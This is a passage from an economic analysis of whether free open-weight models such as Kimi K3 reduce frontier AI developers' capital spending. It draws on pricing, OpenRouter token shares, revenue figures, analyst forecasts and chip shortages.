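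The price difference almost disappears when measured per task. Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task in its index and Sol cost $1.04, so a customer would save about 10% by choosing K3, the weaker model. Opus 4.8, which is about as capable as K3, cost $1.80, so K3 put more price pressure on second-tier closed models than on the best ones. Two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cost only $0.32 and $0.04 per task, but they are weaker than K3.

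The investor Tunguz (2026) compared prices per token in July, assuming nine input tokens for each output token. The median leading open model was about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest was about 90% cheaper.

When K3's weights came out, seven companies were already offering the model on the marketplace OpenRouter, and most charged exactly what Moonshot did, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Free weights should let hosting companies compete until the price falls close to the cost of running the model, but that hadn't happened yet. One reason may be the license, which requires a hosting business to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million a year. The model's size and the shortage of chips probably matter too.

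These prices suggest that by mid-2026 open models had put heavy pressure on prices for routine work, but much less on prices for the most difficult work, where frontier developers hope to recover the cost of their next model.

### The share of use

Open models seem to be far ahead in token use. In the week ending July 19, the leading Chinese models on OpenRouter processed 36.4 trillion tokens and the leading American models processed 7.4 trillion, according to figures from the brokerage Jefferies in Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks 'Massive Capital Destruction' as China Gains Edge* (2026). The Chinese models' share of the combined total was 83%, and their token count was up from 4.4 trillion in late April. The five most-used models in the July week were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*.

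But token counts are a poor guide to revenue. Suppose every token from a Chinese model had sold at DeepSeek V4's output price of 87 cents per million, and every token from an American model at the $25 per million that Anthropic charged for Opus 4.8's output. Customers would have paid about $32 million for the Chinese models' tokens and $185 million for the American models'. The Chinese models would have earned only 15% of the revenue, despite having 83% of the use. The true split is uncertain because prices vary between models and input tokens cost less.

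OpenRouter also misses large companies with negotiated contracts, so its figures probably understate the use of closed models. Leaving out people who run open models on their own computers has the opposite effect. Open models can also gain share without reducing sales of closed ones, since cheap models attract work that nobody would have paid a frontier developer to do.

Some companies are moving work to open models. The delivery company DoorDash has moved what its technology chief calls "lower-level work" to Kimi, Gordon reported. An investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95% of companies' requests, with the remaining 5% going to OpenAI or Anthropic. Whether that would reduce frontier spending depends on how much customers would pay for the 5%.

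### OpenAI's and Anthropic's finances

The two leading closed developers grew quickly in the 18 months between R1 and K3. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) put their combined annualized revenue at $100 billion by July 2026. Professional forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Tunguz wrote that month that Anthropic was about to report its first profitable quarter.

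These results count against the idea that R1 and later open models had made frontier AI unprofitable. But the results came too early to show any effect of K3, and revenue can grow while profit on each sale shrinks.

Investors' willingness to buy shares is a more direct test of Ball's argument. In July, Axios reported that both companies were preparing stock market listings at valuations that depended on frontier AI remaining "scarce, indispensable and lucrative". Anthropic listed in November, four months after K3, so buyers knew about the competition and invested anyway, though perhaps at a lower price than without it. Moonshot has also told its investors that it plans to list in Hong Kong, so giving away its weights hasn't stopped it from seeking new capital.

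### Forecasts and outcomes

Jefferies made the most pessimistic forecast. In late July it repeated its long-held expectation of "massive capital destruction" in the United States as cheaper Chinese open models took over the market. The same report cited projections that the four companies would spend about $695 billion in 2026 and $870 billion in 2027.

Others expected the spending to pay off, or at least to continue. Samana thought "the overall pie will grow enough" to sustain American companies despite Chinese competition. *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) reported that analysts expected demand for computing power to keep rising. Moody's, a credit rating agency, forecast that six companies would spend about $785 billion in 2026 and close to $1 trillion in 2027, but called the eventual return "unclear".

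So far the analysts who predicted rising demand have been right. By October the four companies expected to spend 4–6% more in 2026 than in the projections Jefferies cited, and cloud providers were selling the computing capacity they built. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48%.

Higher spending is consistent with Jefferies' warning, which is about returns. Companies destroy capital by spending a lot and earning too little, so spending more would make the eventual losses larger. Ball predicts that companies will spend less in the first place. Poor returns could also lead to lower spending if companies eventually cut their budgets in response. Ohsung Kwon of Wells Fargo told clients in July that this was now the main question for investors.

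### Why the totals can't settle the question

The figures rule out a large, immediate fall in total capex after either release, but not the possibility that spending would have grown even faster without open models. If the four companies would have increased their spending by 80% in 2025 without R1, for example, they would have spent $452 billion, $36 billion more than they did. That shortfall would not be visible in the table. Even Epoch AI's estimate of the growth trend from 2023 to 2025, 72% a year for a group of five companies, has a margin of error of six percentage points either way.

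Companies decide much of their quarterly spending long in advance. Fitzgerald notes that Google didn't substantially speed up its building until more than a year after ChatGPT's release. With a similar delay, R1 would have affected spending mainly in 2026, and K3 wouldn't have much effect until late 2027. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than four times its capital spending for the year. AI developers have made long commitments too. S&P Global (2025) reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay the cloud company Oracle $60 billion a year. A developer can't easily cancel such a contract when a free competitor appears.

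Shortages can hide a moderate drop in how much companies want to spend. Suppose the four companies wanted to spend $800 billion in 2026, but suppliers could deliver only $730 billion worth of equipment and buildings. If an open model reduced the desired amount to $750 billion, the companies would still spend $730 billion. Microsoft's late deliveries show that such limits are real. Memory chips are also scarce, and analysts told Roytburg that they expected little new supply until 2028. The International Energy Agency has named delays in grid connections as another limit, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026).

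Shortages also inflate the totals. Contract prices for the most common type of memory rose 20–30% in the third quarter of 2026, so part of the growth in spending reflects higher prices rather than more capacity.

The capex totals cover much more than training, including data centers that serve customers or host open models, and Amazon's warehouses. At 2025 prices, the roughly 12,000 H100 chips needed to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would cost about $375 million, or 0.05% of the four companies' forecast spending for 2026. A realistic frontier training run would need more chips, and the experiments that lead up to it use far more compute than this estimate suggests. Still, developers could halve their training budgets without noticeably changing the total.

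### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

The most useful figure would be the amount each frontier developer spends on training and research, separate from the amount it spends on serving customers. Ball's claim would gain strong support if spending on training and research fell after a major open release while spending on serving customers kept rising. The amount matters more than the share, because a developer that raised its research spending from $60 billion to $90 billion while its total compute spending doubled from $100 billion to $200 billion would be speeding up, even though research fell from 60% to 45% of the total. Anthropic has proposed that companies regularly publish how they use their compute, which would make this test possible.

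Since late 2026 the test has been harder to interpret because some developers slow down on purpose. Anthropic delayed a training run for safety reasons, and OpenAI paused training for a time. A smaller research budget in 2027 could reflect caution rather than lost profits. The developer's prices would help distinguish these explanations, because if open models were the cause, its profit margins on difficult work should have fallen before its research budget did.

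Share prices offer a faster but noisier test now that Anthropic is listed. If Anthropic's shares fall after an open-weight release while those of chipmakers and hosting companies rise, investors probably expect profits to move from developers to the companies that run models. If all of them fall, as many AI-related stocks did in July 2026, investors may expect less overall demand for computing, or may be reacting to something else.

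The opposite hypothesis is that competition makes leading developers hurry. If that is right, closed developers should respond to a strong open release by releasing their next models earlier than planned and raising their training budgets, most of all where the open model has nearly caught up.

When the chip shortage ends, companies will be able to build as much as they choose, so any loss of interest should quickly become visible. Matt Bryson, an analyst at Wedbush, told Roytburg that memory prices would move immediately if the largest buyers cut their orders. If orders fell mainly among frontier developers while companies that host open models kept buying, that would be the clearest sign that free models were reducing investment in the frontier.
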